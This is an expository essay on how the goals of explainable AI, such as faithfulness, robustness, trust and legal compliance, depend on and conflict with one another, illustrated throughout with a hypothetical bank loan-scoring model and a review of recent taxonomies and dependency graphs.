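# How the Goals of Explainable AI Depend on and Conflict with One Another

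## What are the goals of explainable AI, and what is each goal about?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research into making AI systems and their outputs understandable to people. The demand for it comes mostly from machine learning. A modern model can contain millions of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts until the outputs fit the data. No person writes down how those numbers turn an input into an output. Some models, such as short decision trees, are simple enough for people to follow directly. For the rest, researchers rely largely on post-hoc explanations, which they produce after training without changing the model. These explanations can be local, covering a single output, or global, covering the whole model. Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2024) found in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* that there is no explicit agreement on what many of the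 field's terms mean.

"Understandable to people" also leaves open which people. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, define an explainable system as one that gives details or reasons that make its functioning clear to a given audience. Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, distinguish five classes of stakeholder. For a model that a bank uses to score loan applicants, these would be the developers who built the model, the bank that deployed it, the loan officers who read the scores, the applicants and the regulator. These groups want different things from an explanation, which is one reason the field has so many goals.

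### Four explanations of one refusal

Suppose the bank's model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the bank lends at 0.60 or above. One applicant earns €30,000 a year, owes €9,000 and has held her job for eight months. She scores 0.52, so the bank refuses her a loan.

An attribution gives each input a number for its influence on the output. If the average applicant scores 0.66, an attribution might split the applicant's 0.14 shortfall from that average into −0.12 for debt, −0.05 for the short time in the job, −0.02 for postcode and +0.05 for income. SHAP, one of the most widely used methods, produces numbers that add up in this way. The applicant learns which inputs influenced her score but has to interpret that influence herself. Longo and colleagues give an example from image recognition in which an attribution highlights the teeth in a photograph as the reason for the label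 "young adult", but the viewer cannot tell whether the white colour or the smile mattered.

A counterfactual explanation gives a changed input that would have led to a different output. If her debts had been €6,000, she would have scored 0.61 and got the loan. This is more useful to her in practice than the −0.12, and it is the basis for recourse, which means advice on what to change to get a better decision. But lower debt is only one of several ways to get the loan, and another year in her job might also have been enough.

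A surrogate is a simple model fitted to the behaviour of the complicated one. For the bank, it might be a single rule that refuses anyone whose debts exceed a quarter of their income and who has been in their job for less than a year. The rule covers this applicant. Across all applicants, it might agree with the real model 92 times in 100, and for the other 8 it gives the wrong decision and a reason for it. These categories overlap in practice. LIME, another popular method, fits a surrogate around one applicant and then derives attributions from it.

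If the bank's model is a language model that reads the application as text, it can also write out reasoning before it gives an answer. It might write that the debts are high for this income and the job is recent, and that refusal is therefore prudent. This comes closest to what a loan officer would say, but it may not match the computation behind the score, and there are few tools for checking whether it does. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) sorts the ways of evaluating explanations proposed in 362 publications into 41 groups. The literature supported 25 of the groups for attributions and 2 for explanations in natural language.

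### How the lists of goals grew

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues reviewed about 400 contributions and found that hardly any fully agreed on what an explainable model should achieve. They listed nine goals: trustworthiness, causality, transferability, informativeness, confidence, fairness, accessibility, interactivity and privacy awareness. Two years later, Langer and colleagues searched more than 100 publications and identified 29 goals. They matched each goal with the stakeholders most likely to hold it, such as debugging with developers, usability with users, fairness with the people a decision affects, and accountability with regulators. Most of the publications only asserted that explanations would serve the goal. Langer and colleagues list seven sources for safety and four for security, none of which investigated the goal empirically.

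More technical lists cover the qualities of explanations themselves. According to *XAI Desiderata* (Němeček, Krutský and colleagues, 2025), Nauta and colleagues proposed 12 such properties, and Fresz and colleagues extended them to 17. Dembinsky and colleagues settled on only seven. The longest list here comes from *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* (Zhang, Wang and Hermanns, 2026), which consolidates goals from across disciplines into a vocabulary of 51 entries.

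Zhang and colleagues complain that the earlier lists treat a technical property such as fidelity, a state of mind such as trust and an institutional outcome such as legal compliance as the same kind of goal, and do not relate the goals to one another. This criticism is mostly fair, although Dembinsky and colleagues loosely rank their seven goals, with fidelity as the foundation, and a few legal scholars have mapped technical goals onto legal ones. To address the problem, Zhang and colleagues draw graphs of which goals presuppose which. They also sort the goals by what each one constrains, which is simpler and useful even to a reader who doubts the graphs.

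### What each goal constrains

The sorting has five bins: the AI system, the explanation method, the explanation as a finished object, the person, and the institution.

Fairness, model robustness, safety and security concern the system. Model robustness means that the output stays correct or stable when something disturbs the input, by accident or on purpose. A mistyped house number should not move the applicant from 0.52 to 0.65, and neither should a trick such as splitting one debt across two accounts. The lists do little to explain safety and security. The entries in Zhang and colleagues' vocabulary, taken from Langer and colleagues, are "assess and increase a system's safety" and the same phrase with "security". In ordinary engineering usage, safety means that the system does not cause unacceptable harm, and security means that it withstands attacks. The loan model is unsafe if a broken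 data feed leads it to approve loans that will ruin the borrowers. It is insecure if an outsider can copy it or extract other customers' records.

Faithfulness, a property of the explanation method, is the degree to which an explanation reflects how the model reaches its output. If postcode strongly influenced the refusal, a faithful attribution gives postcode a large number. *How should an explanation be?* (Bringas Colmenarejo, State and Comandé, 2025) uses the same name for a weaker test, the share of cases in which explanation and model give the same prediction. An explanation can do well on this test and still be unfaithful in the first sense. The bank's surrogate, for example, could match 92 decisions in 100 by using debt and job tenure while the model relied on postcode, provided the three tend to be correlated among the bank's customers.

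Explanation robustness means that the explanation changes little when the input changes slightly. Two applicants who differ by €10 in income and receive the same score should not get different main reasons for it. Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues add a sensible exception for cases where the predictions differ.

Stability across retraining is easy to confuse with this, but here the applicant stays the same and the model changes. The bank retrains the model on the same records with a different random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. The applicant scores 0.52 both times, but the main reason given for her score is debt in March and job tenure in April. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists the shuffling of the data and the random starting weights among the causes of such variation. The variation can be large.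 *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) describes an experiment in which 50 models had the same training and test data and differed only in the seed. The importance ranking was unstable for 102 pairs of features, 23 percent of the total, and the worst pair had a flip rate of 0.51, about that of a coin toss.

This kind of stability is a debatable goal for explanations. Dembinsky and colleagues reject the demand that different models should yield similar explanations, because two models can behave alike but work quite differently inside. If the retrained loan model relies on job tenure, an explanation based on debt, as before, would be stable but false. The applicant still has a grievance, though it may be against the bank's training procedure.

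Monitoring also depends mainly on the method. Zhang and colleagues define it as ongoing observation of the model's performance, including shifts in the incoming data and changes in the explanations. The bank might check every month whether its applicants still resemble those in the training data, and whether debt still has as much weight in the model as it did last year.

Complexity and accessibility are goals for the finished explanation. The complexity goal is to make the explanation simpler without losing what is essential. A common measure is the number of conditions in an explanatory rule, and by that measure the bank's two-condition rule is simpler than one with forty. Accessibility, in Zhang and colleagues' sense, means that the explanation is easily, prominently and adequately available. For example, the bank gives its reasons in the refusal letter, where the applicant will see them.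 Zhang and colleagues took this definition from Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, who would put accessibility in a different category. They think it is about how easy an explanation is to find, which depends on things like a web interface rather than on the explanation itself. Such disagreements are normal because the categories rest on the judgement of the people doing the sorting. Zhang and colleagues assign most goals to several categories at once, with stronger ties to some than to others.

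Understandability means that the intended reader can grasp the explanation, so it depends on both the explanation and the reader. A table of attributions may be just what a data scientist needs to debug the loan model but useless to the applicant.

Trust is a property of the person, not the system. Langer and colleagues describe the more careful goal as calibrating trust rather than simply increasing it, because too much trust does damage as well as too little. A loan officer who trusts the model too much passes on its mistakes, and one who trusts it too little redoes every case by hand.

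Finally, accountability and legal compliance are the institution's responsibility. If the refusal was wrong, someone at the bank must be answerable for it, and there must be records of how it happened. An explanation can be part of those records, but the bank still has to assign someone to be answerable.

### Repairing the wrong thing

Sorting the goals this way shows which part of a system needs fixing. Suppose the bank refuses 30 percent of applicants from one district and 15 percent of equally reliable applicants from everywhere else. After complaints, it redesigns the explanation screen with plainer wording, a better chart and a link to advice. The refusal rates stay at 30 and 15 percent because the bank scores applicants before it shows them the screen. Zhang and colleagues single out the mistake of trying to fix a system's bias through its explanation interface alone.

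Langer and colleagues distinguish two ways a goal such as fairness can be satisfied. It is satisfied in substance when the system is fair, and epistemically when a stakeholder is in a position to know whether and to what extent the system is fair. Explanations mainly help with the epistemic kind. For some goals, that understanding also helps satisfy the goal in substance. For example, a loan officer who understands a recommendation is freer to depart from it, so the explanation directly increases her autonomy. Explanations contribute less directly to fairness. An attribution may show a developer that postcode weighs heavily, which is valuable, but someone still has to change the model.

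The confusion can also be deliberate. Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues discuss fair-washing, in which a company supplies explanations that make a model look fairer than it is. The bank could publish a surrogate rule that leaves out postcode and agrees with most of the model's decisions. The explanation on the screen would look fairer, but applicants from the district would be worse off because they would have less written evidence to support a complaint.

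The opposite error is to blame the explanation for a fault in the model. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) describes a medical classifier that separates sick from healthy patients using patient information in the background of the image. An explanation that highlights the background looks absurd to a doctor, but it correctly shows what this classifier uses. If the loan officer sees the hour of application among the top reasons for a refusal, either the attribution method is at fault or the model uses the hour. She cannot tell which by judging whether the explanation is plausible, and the two faults need different repairs.

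### One word, several goals

Langer and colleagues warned that authors use one term for different goals and different terms for the same goal. "Robustness" is the most troublesome case. Zhang and colleagues give it two entries, one for the AI system and one for the explanation, but list the same two synonyms, "consistency" and "continuity", under both. Dembinsky and colleagues treat those synonyms as distinct. They use continuity to mean that similar inputs get similar explanations, and consistency to mean that repeated runs give the same explanation. A paper that reports "robustness" needs to specify whether it means the model's or the explanation's, because either can be robust when the other is not. In the loan model, adding €10 to an applicant's income may leave the score at 0.52 but switch the main reason from debt to job tenure, so the model is robust at that point and the explanation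 is not. For another applicant, the same €10 may raise the score from 0.59 to 0.61 and turn a refusal into a loan, while debt remains the main reason.

"Confidence" has a similar problem. In Langer and colleagues' table it is something the user feels when working with the system, whereas Barredo Arrieta and colleagues treat it as a property of the model that generalises robustness and stability.

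"Accessibility" has at least three meanings. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues use it for what lets end users, including people without technical training, help improve and develop a model. Zhang and colleagues use it to mean ready availability. In web design and disability law, it normally means that disabled people can use the thing in question. A bank that invited a panel of customers to comment on its loan model could claim accessibility in the first sense, even if it released the reasons for its decisions only on written request. If it instead printed the reasons at the top of every letter as a bar chart, it could claim accessibility in the second sense, even though a blind applicant's screen reader could not read the chart.

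## What does it mean for one goal to depend on another?

Researchers often say that one goal of explainable AI relies on, requires or presupposes another. These words cover at least four different relations, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

The tightest kind of dependence is by definition, where B is part of what A means. Speith, Speith and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability as a Requirement for Hardware*, quote a definition by Chazette and colleagues, under which an aspect of a system is explainable to a person in a given context if and only if someone or something can give that person information that enables them to understand it. If the refused loan applicant cannot understand the decision from her attributions or from anything else the bank could give her, then by this definition the loan model is not explainable to her. No experiment could show otherwise,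 so a critic would have to propose a different definition.

Goal A depends causally on goal B if B brings A about or makes it more likely. Experiments can test this. *How Does Users' App Knowledge Influence the Preferred Level of Detail* (2025) describes an online survey of 162 people, some of whom saw misleading explanations while others saw only the system's predictions. Those shown the explanations rated their trust significantly higher and moved their own predictions closer to the system's. So explanations can increase trust without being faithful.

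Evidential dependence means that people need B to find out whether A holds. The usual example is fairness. An attribution that gives postcode a large value would alert the bank's regulator to a problem, though the model's fairness doesn't depend on whether she sees it. She may also find out without an explanation of any single decision, since the high refusal rate in one district would warn her. Many claims of evidential dependence weaken like this once somebody looks for a second source of evidence.

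The last relation is justificatory dependence, in which A needs B to be justified. It applies to things people can have good or bad grounds for, such as trust, reliance and decisions. The people who saw misleading explanations in the survey had more trust but no better grounds for it. A loan officer who relies on the model because she has seen faithful explanations of its decisions has better grounds, provided the explanations show that the decisions were based on sensible reasons.

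One goal can involve several of these relations. Speith and colleagues also quote a definition of trustworthiness by Kästner and colleagues, which requires that the system work properly in its context and that a person who came to believe this would be justified. Both conditions are part of trustworthiness by definition, but explanations are only a possible source of the justification. A long record of correct decisions might also provide it. Speith and colleagues use the definition to argue that explaining the software is not enough. If the chip that runs the loan model is faulty, the system does not work properly, and no attribution for the model will reveal the fault.

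### From explanation to satisfied stakeholder

Langer and colleagues give a mainly causal account. An explanation method provides information, the information helps a stakeholder understand the system, and this understanding affects how far the stakeholder's goals are satisfied. Context influences the last two steps. Time pressure, for example, can reduce how much a person understands from the same information.

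At the bank, the method might be SHAP and the information might be the value of −0.12 it gives for debt. The applicant understands from this that her income is not the obstacle, so she pays off €3,000 instead of looking for a better-paid job, and she gets the loan. The process can fail at any step. SHAP might give a misleading number, or the letter might present a good number so badly that she misreads it. She might also understand the explanation but not have €3,000. Asking applicants only whether they were satisfied would not show which step failed. Langer and colleagues therefore want researchers to measure understanding separately, for instance by having people predict the model's output for a given profile.

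The last step in this account can go in either direction. People who understand little about a system may trust it because they do not know when it fails. Learning when it fails may lower their trust, even though it helps them judge how much trust the system deserves. In an earlier experiment by Langer and others, extra information about an automated system for selecting job candidates made the system seem more transparent but reduced people's acceptance of it. Sometimes the step has no effect. Langer and colleagues cite a finding by Kizilcec that explanatory information changed how fair people found a process only when the outcome violated their expectations.

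Langer and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that satisfying goals requires understanding. This is plausible for the epistemic side of a goal, such as knowing whether the model is fair, but too strong for fairness itself. The bank could make its model fairer by collecting better data on applicants from the neglected district, without anyone needing to understand the model better. Speith and colleagues call every goal "downstream" of explainability, and their claim has the same limit.

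### Rankings and catalogues

Dembinsky and colleagues consider only the qualities of explanations, and they rank seven of them. Fidelity, which covers both correctness and completeness, is the foundation. Consistency and continuity come next, because without them explanations may change for reasons unrelated to the model. Parsimony (a short explanation) and plausibility (one that fits human expectations) follow, since they make an explanation easier to understand but do not show that it is reliable. Coverage and efficiency come last, as a bonus. They consider an exact order implausible and accept that some uses may call for weighting the properties differently or ignoring one.

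Fidelity is a foundation in the sense that the other properties lose their value without it, because nobody benefits from a false explanation, however stable or concise. An explanation can still have those properties without fidelity. Dembinsky and colleagues give the example of an explanation that names the same concept whatever the input. The bank could do this by telling every refused applicant "your debts are too high". The explanation is short and instant, every refused applicant gets one, similar applicants get similar explanations, and repeated runs agree. It therefore does well on five of the seven properties, even though it is false for anyone with no debts. The ranking is an argument about why the properties matter, which is closest to justificatory dependence, and a low fidelity score does not predict low scores on the rest.

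An explanation can also score well on completeness, one part of fidelity, without scoring well on correctness, the other part. Dembinsky and colleagues describe a heatmap that highlights the whole image. It is complete because it includes every relevant region, but it is neither short nor likely to be correct.

Requirements engineers, who work out what a piece of software must do and how well, treat explainability as one quality of a system among others, such as security or speed. *How Can We Develop Explainable Systems?* (2022) reports a catalogue of 57 quality aspects on which explainability can have both positive and negative effects. Developers consult such catalogues to find conflicts between qualities before they settle on a design, a process called trade-off analysis. The entries are claims about causal influence, which differ from claims about prerequisites. For example, a detailed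 explanation might slow down a loan officer even though she cannot do her job without some explanation.

Deters, Droste and Schneider argue in *A Means to what End?* that explainability is a means to goals such as transparency and user satisfaction, so how to evaluate it depends on which goal it is meant to serve. Deters and others later built a quality model for explainability, made up of aspects, criteria and metrics. Its supplement, *Literature references for the Explainability Quality Model* (2024), traces each of these to earlier papers. However, a criterion's inclusion in several papers does not show that explainability depends on it.

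Some requirements include a dependency in their definition. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) lists requirements for self-explainable systems and considers many of them optional. To meet its correctness requirement, an explanation must be deducible from provably correct models of the system and its context. These models could be engineering documents such as architecture diagrams. If the bank's surrogate happens to give the right reason for a refusal, the reason still fails the requirement, because nobody deduced it from a proven description of the loan model. Correctness in this sense depends on proof, which makes it a much stricter requirement than faithfulness.

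### The framework of Zhang and colleagues

Zhang and colleagues offer a general procedure for drawing dependencies that begins by classifying goals along three axes. The first axis is the goal's target, which can be a system, method, explanation, person or institution.

The second axis is the functional role, or what the goal is for. Epistemic goals serve knowledge about the system, action-guiding goals help people intervene or decide, and protective goals reduce harm. Psychological goals concern human understanding and experience, and normative goals concern moral, legal or institutional justification. A goal can have more than one role. For example, one team may want faithfulness to know how a model works, while another may want it to win users' trust. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Sterz and colleagues on human oversight as support for the five roles, because the conditions in that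 work fit the same scheme. Hermanns co-wrote both papers, so this support is not fully independent.

The third axis is the mode of justification, the kind of reason that supports a goal. Descriptive goals, such as accuracy, rest on measurable properties or formal proofs. Instrumental goals, such as keeping explanations simple, are worth having as a means to something else. Normative goals, such as autonomy, rest on ethical or social commitments. Meta-normative goals, such as legal compliance and informed consent, regulate which other demands are legitimate and how far they extend. Zhang and colleagues want this axis to stop people from trading off an ethical obligation against a technical score without an ethical argument. They classify fairness as a protective goal for the system with a meta-normative justification, because someone has to decide which of several competing formal definitions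 should apply.

Three steps follow the classification. First, experts choose a few final goals, ideally for a concrete scenario, and work backwards through the vocabulary to the goals they depend on. Second, they draw arrows between the goals. An arrow from B to A means that people must satisfy B before they can meaningfully pursue A. Zhang and colleagues describe the arrows as epistemic, technical and interactional prerequisites rather than strict logical or causal relations. Third, the experts revise the graph until they reach a stable consensus.

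In the second step they assess how feasible each goal is, using four criteria. A goal is epistemically accessible if researchers have analysed it well enough to define it clearly, and formalisable if they have expressed it in formal terms, such as an equation. It is algorithmically implementable if existing computational methods can achieve it, and evaluable if there are clear metrics for how far a system or explanation meets it. The goal "Use at most three conditions in each rule" meets all four criteria, but "Make the refusal understandable to every applicant" does not clearly meet even the first.

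The answers sort goals into three levels of feasibility. A goal is operationalisable if it meets all four criteria. It is mechanism-dependent if it first needs a new mechanism in the AI system, the explanation method or an institution. A downstream goal may be unachievable while the mechanisms it presupposes are infeasible. XAI alone cannot achieve such a goal, though it may be a crucial part of the solution. Zhang and colleagues add that a low rating does not make a goal invalid, and that people may still meet it adequately in a particular case.

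The third step turns the gaps into research tasks and identifies which disciplines should do them. Most of the work goes into the mechanism-dependent goals, because progress along a chain of prerequisites stops at these goals.

### The graph for human oversight

The first of two worked cases concerns a person who oversees a system to prevent harm. This person should be able to detect and reject malicious inputs and correct the system's errors. Zhang and colleagues derive two final goals from this, responsibility and performance, and their graph connects these two with 15 other goals.

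For responsibility, they start from conditions that an overseer must meet, such as knowing enough and being able to influence the outcome, and translate these into goals for explanations. The overseer needs timely explanations that she can understand, that fit the context and that point to something she can do. Zhang and colleagues place goals for the explanation method and the explanation itself at the base, then goals for the system, then goals for people.

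They spell out the chain to performance most fully. Performance depends on security and safety, which they combine into a single goal called resilience. Resilience depends on model robustness, which in turn depends on explanation robustness. For the bank, this implies a surprising order of work. The bank would first make sure that an extra €10 of income does not change the main reason for an applicant's score, and then that it does not change the score. Next it would protect the system against attacks and failures, and only then could it meaningfully try to improve its lending decisions. The first link is especially debatable.

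Zhang and colleagues then check the literature for ways to achieve or measure the goals in this graph:

| Goal | What the literature offers | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Tests that disturb inputs or check counterfactuals for consistency | |
| Explanation robustness and model robustness | Stress tests on data unlike the training data | |
| Complexity | Constraints that keep explanations sparse | |
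| Monitoring | Anomaly detection, estimates of uncertainty | |
| Actionability (explanations that help people intervene) | Intervention protocols fixed in advance | |
| Distinction (separating relevant from irrelevant factors) | Formal definitions and evaluation methods | Well-developed algorithms within XAI |
| Chronology (preferring more recent causes) | Formal definitions and evaluation methods | Explanation methods with causal structure |
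| Effectiveness, contextualisation, understandability | Wide discussion | Precise definitions |
| Resilience | Definitions and implementations that do not use XAI | An account of what explanations contribute |

The last row raises a problem for the graph. If engineers can already define and build resilience without XAI, it is hard to see why resilience should depend, two links down, on the robustness of explanations. Zhang and colleagues treat the contribution of explanations as an open research question, but the graph already shows resilience as depending on explanations.

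The assessment also showed that two goals may each be feasible while the techniques for achieving them do not fit together, a difficulty that the graph's arrows do not represent. Most of the goals in the graph rely on attributions, but actionability is easier to achieve with concept-based methods, which explain outputs through human-level ideas such as "unstable employment" instead of individual inputs. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose research on coordinating such techniques. They also propose building causal structure into explanation methods and studying what makes an explanation effective for a human overseer.

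### The graph for a legal audit

The second case is an audit that an AI system must pass before it can enter the market. The audit extends over time and involves several organisations, whereas an overseer has to intervene while the system is running. The final goals here are legal compliance and informed consent.

Zhang and colleagues group the system's goals, including model robustness, resilience, privacy, generalisation and performance, in one box and the institution's goals in another. A single arrow from the first box to the second means that every system goal is a prerequisite for every institutional goal. Accessibility, understandability and discovery come before the system box and are prerequisites for all the system's goals. By discovery, they mean the ability to gain new knowledge about the system through explanations.

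Zhang and colleagues justify this last claim by the scenario, in which the auditors rely on XAI for the information they need to judge whether the system meets the requirements. Without explanations, these auditors cannot know whether the model is robust. The arrows are therefore evidential. A loan model can itself withstand typing errors even if no accessible explanation of it exists.

Even so, the claim holds only because the scenario leaves the auditors no other source of information. In assessing feasibility, Zhang and colleagues find that most of the system's goals already have established metrics that do not involve XAI. For example, an auditor could add €10 to the incomes of 10,000 applicants and count how many decisions change. Zhang and colleagues also say that, except for fairness, researchers have hardly explored how explanations could demonstrate or certify such properties. Real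 auditors with access to the model would often have good reason to start with the metrics.

The arrow between the boxes is also too broad. It makes informed consent depend on performance, but people can give informed consent to something that works badly if they know that it does. Patients do this when they join a trial of a drug that will probably not help them. An applicant could agree to let an error-prone model assess her if the bank told her the error rate and offered a human assessment as an alternative. The arrow is easier to defend as a sequence of events in this scenario. A system that fails the audit never reaches the market, so nobody is asked to consent to its use. This reasoning relies on the market approval process and would not apply to a system already in use.

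### Do the arrows fit together?

Zhang and colleagues' graphs do not follow their own general advice on which way the arrows should point. They advise that goals for explanations generally presuppose goals for the system, which in turn are grounded in goals for people and institutions. But their oversight graph has explanation goals at the base, then system goals, then human goals, and in their audit graph the system's goals must come before the institution's. An expert who took the advice literally would draw many of these arrows in the opposite direction.

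Read charitably, the advice may be about purposes. The bank wants faithful attributions because it wants a fair model, and it wants a fair model because it owes its customers fair treatment. The graphs show prerequisites, which run the other way, from the means to the end. But Zhang and colleagues do not draw this distinction, and directly after the advice they say that arrows can represent these dependencies. Some of the advised arrows would also be false if they showed prerequisites. A faithful explanation does not require a fair model, and it is most useful when the model is unfair.

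Resilience raises a related problem because it is a protective goal in the oversight graph and an epistemic one in the audit graph. Zhang and colleagues note this difference and attribute it to the different scenarios. In Langer and colleagues' terms, the overseer needs the system to be resilient in substance, while the auditor needs to know whether it is. These two goals have different prerequisites. The bank can make its system resilient with backup servers and access controls, but an auditor needs test results and records to know that it has done so. Because both goals are called resilience, readers can easily assume that an arrow in one graph also holds in the other when it does not.

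A chain of true dependence claims can also lead to a false conclusion if it mixes different kinds of dependence. Suppose the bank's decisions stay accurate only if its data feed works, which is a causal dependence. Suppose also that the bank can find out whether the feed works only from a monthly report, which is an evidential dependence. It does not follow that the decisions are accurate only if the report arrives, because the feed can work even when the report is lost. The graphs do not label their arrows as causal, evidential or anything else, so a reader who follows several arrows cannot be sure that the first goal has any bearing on the last.

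Zhang and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They call the graphs structured conceptual models, built from literature and interpretation, and say they did not learn the dependencies from data. The graphs rest on expert judgement, so other experts could reasonably draw them differently, and nobody has validated the framework on a large scale.

They still consider the graphs useful, mainly because the usual alternative is a flat list of goals that a method should meet all at once, which gives a researcher no place to start. A graph makes the assumed dependencies explicit, so a lawyer and a computer scientist can disagree about a particular arrow. It also helps researchers see why a final goal is out of reach and break a broad demand such as accountability into tasks small enough to benchmark. These are good reasons to draw a graph even if some of the arrows turn out to be wrong, but they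 are weaker reasons to spend money in the order the arrows suggest.

To validate the graphs, Zhang and colleagues propose consulting more experts, running annotation studies and developing benchmarks from the graphs. If two groups of experts independently drew similar graphs, that would show their judgements are reproducible, but both groups could share the same mistake. The bank could test causal arrows more directly by giving some loan officers faithful explanations and others deliberately unfaithful ones, then comparing how many of the model's errors each group corrects. To test evidential arrows, it could give two groups of auditors the ordinary metrics, give only one group explanations as well, and compare how many of a model's known faults each group finds.

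## Do trust and good decisions depend on faithful explanations?

Researchers most often treat faithfulness as the goal on which the others depend. Dembinsky and colleagues rank it first, and Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, hold that most uses of explanations require it. For example, a developer who uses an unfaithful explanation to find the source of an error may repair the wrong part of the model. Here the developer uses the explanation directly as evidence about the model. The connection to trust and good decisions is less direct, and whether they require faithfulness depends partly on what researchers measure as faithfulness.

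### Measuring faithfulness

A common test is to remove the features that an explanation ranks highest and measure how far the model's output falls. If the model relies on those features, the output should fall quickly.

Suppose a second applicant has a high income, no debts and fifteen years in the same job. He scores 0.90 and gets his loan. For applicants like him, the model starts at 0.66, adds 0.16 for a high income or no debts (having both adds nothing more) and adds 0.08 for long job tenure. It does not use the postcode. To remove a feature, the bank replaces his value for it with a typical customer's. Explanation A ranks his features as income, debts, job tenure, postcode. Explanation B ranks them as postcode, job tenure, income, debts.

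| Features removed | Score, following A | Score, following B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| First | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| First two | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| First three | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| All four | 0.66 | 0.66 |

Averaged over the four removals, the score is 0.16 below its starting point for A and 0.10 below for B, so A counts as more faithful. *xAI-CV* (2025) describes the same procedure for images, where the tester disturbs the most important pixels first. In an insertion test, the tester instead adds the most important pixels first, and the output should rise quickly.

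The example also shows a weakness of the test. Removing income alone does not change the score, because the applicant still gets the 0.16 for having no debts. Two measures by DeYoung and others can rank explanations differently in this situation. Comprehensiveness is how far the score falls when the tester removes the features an explanation names, and a larger fall is better. Sufficiency is how far the score falls when the tester keeps only those features, and a smaller fall is better. Suppose one explanation names only income and another names only job tenure. The job tenure explanation does better on comprehensiveness, because removing job tenure lowers the score by 0.08 and removing income does not lower it at all. The income explanation does better on sufficiency, because the score falls by 0.08 when the tester keeps only income and by 0.16 when the tester keeps only job tenure.

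A third measure, infidelity, checks whether the attribution predicts the effect of changes to the input. For an attribution φ, an input x, a change I and a model score s, it is the average over many changes of

(φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

Suppose an attribution assigns −0.02 to each €1,000 of the refused applicant's debt. Removing €3,000 of debt should then raise her score by 0.06. Her score actually rises by 0.09, from 0.52 to 0.61. The attribution is off by 0.03, so this change contributes a squared error of 0.0009 to its infidelity, and lower infidelity is better.

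Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of these three measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that faithfulness leaves several choices open: which changed inputs to compare, what counts as agreement between explanation and model, and how to combine the results. The intended use has to justify these choices. A regulator who wants to know whether the bank would have refused an applicant without using the postcode needs something like comprehensiveness, while a loan officer who wants to know whether the stated reasons were enough for the refusal needs something like sufficiency. So anyone who claims that a goal depends on faithfulness needs to specify which kind.

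Removing features can also create inputs unlike anything in the training data. If the bank removes income by setting it to zero, the model scores a man with fifteen years of employment and no income. His score may fall more because that combination is unusual than because of the weight the model gives to income. One alternative, called ROAR, retrains the model after removing the features. This avoids the unusual inputs, but it tests a new model, which may have learned to rely on debts instead.

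Another kind of test changes the model instead of the input, by replacing the model's parameters (weights) with random numbers. If the explanation stays the same, it does not depend on what the model learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) popularized this test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Saliency maps are attributions that highlight influential regions of an image, and the researchers found that some existing methods for producing them depended on neither the model nor the data. They compared these methods to edge detection, which outlines the objects in an image without any training. Such a map can look convincing because it outlines the right object.

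However, passing this test proves little. Suppose an attribution method always reversed the signs, reporting that the refused applicant's debts counted in her favour and her income against her. It would still pass, because its numbers would change whenever the weights changed, but it would be wrong about the direction of every influence.

The bank can test what an attribution implies about debt by changing the debt and looking at the score, even if it can't interpret the model's weights. This test covers only the changes that somebody thought to try, but it does provide some check on faithfulness. Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, therefore goes too far in doubting that anyone can check faithfulness. Robbins's view treats an explanation like a translation from a language that nobody can read, so nobody can judge its quality.

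### Felt trust and warranted trust

Trustworthiness, unlike trust, is a property of the system. *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability* (Kästner, Langer and colleagues, 2021) gives examples in which a person's trust doesn't match the system's trustworthiness. A judge may greatly trust a system for assessing defendants that is in fact racist, which is unwarranted trust. An elderly driver may distrust a navigation system even though he knows it works reliably, which is failed trust.

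People can feel trust in a system without faithful explanations, as the survey with misleading explanations showed. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared truthful explanations with random ones in an experiment. When the classifier was accurate, people reported about the same trust with either kind, and more trust with no explanation. But they followed the classifier's recommendations more often when the explanations were truthful. Faithfulness can therefore influence what people do even when it does not change how much trust they report.

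No kind of explanation reliably produces trust. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) cites a review by Rong and others in which only about half of the studies comparing explanations with no explanations or placebos found a positive effect on trust. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) found that trust scores rose whether people received the explanation as a visual display, as rules or in ordinary language. Kästner and colleagues suggest three reasons why an explanation might not raise trust: the person may already trust the system completely, be unable to use the explanation, or learn from it that the system has a problem. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) distinguishes between using explanations to help people recognise correct predictions and using them to help people recognise wrong ones.

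The argument that warranted trust does need faithfulness can be set out for the loan officer as follows:

1. Her trust in the model is warranted only if the model works properly and she has good grounds for believing that it does.
2. Her only grounds are the explanations she has seen.
3. An explanation gives her good grounds only if it is faithful.
4. Therefore her trust is warranted only if the explanations are faithful.

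The first premise follows from Kästner and colleagues' two-part definition of trustworthiness. The second is often false, because the model's record of repaid loans could also give her good grounds.

Whether the third premise holds depends on what justification means. Kästner and colleagues adopt an internalist view, on which a belief is justified by reasons available to the person who holds it. Suppose the bank showed the officer careful tests in which the explanations appeared faithful, but the tests contained an error she could not have discovered. On an internalist view, she would still be justified in relying on the explanations, because strictly she needs only good reason to think they are faithful. On the rival externalist view, justification also requires a reliable connection to the truth, so the third premise holds as it stands.

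Warranted trust does not always depend on faithful explanations, but trust based on explanations is warranted only if they are faithful, or at least if there is good evidence that they are. Surveys of how much people trust a system cannot test this, because they don't measure whether that trust is warranted. The literature pays little attention to the difference between trust and warranted trust. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) found that many papers assumed explainability would build trust, but rarely discussed whether the explanations were accurate or reliable.

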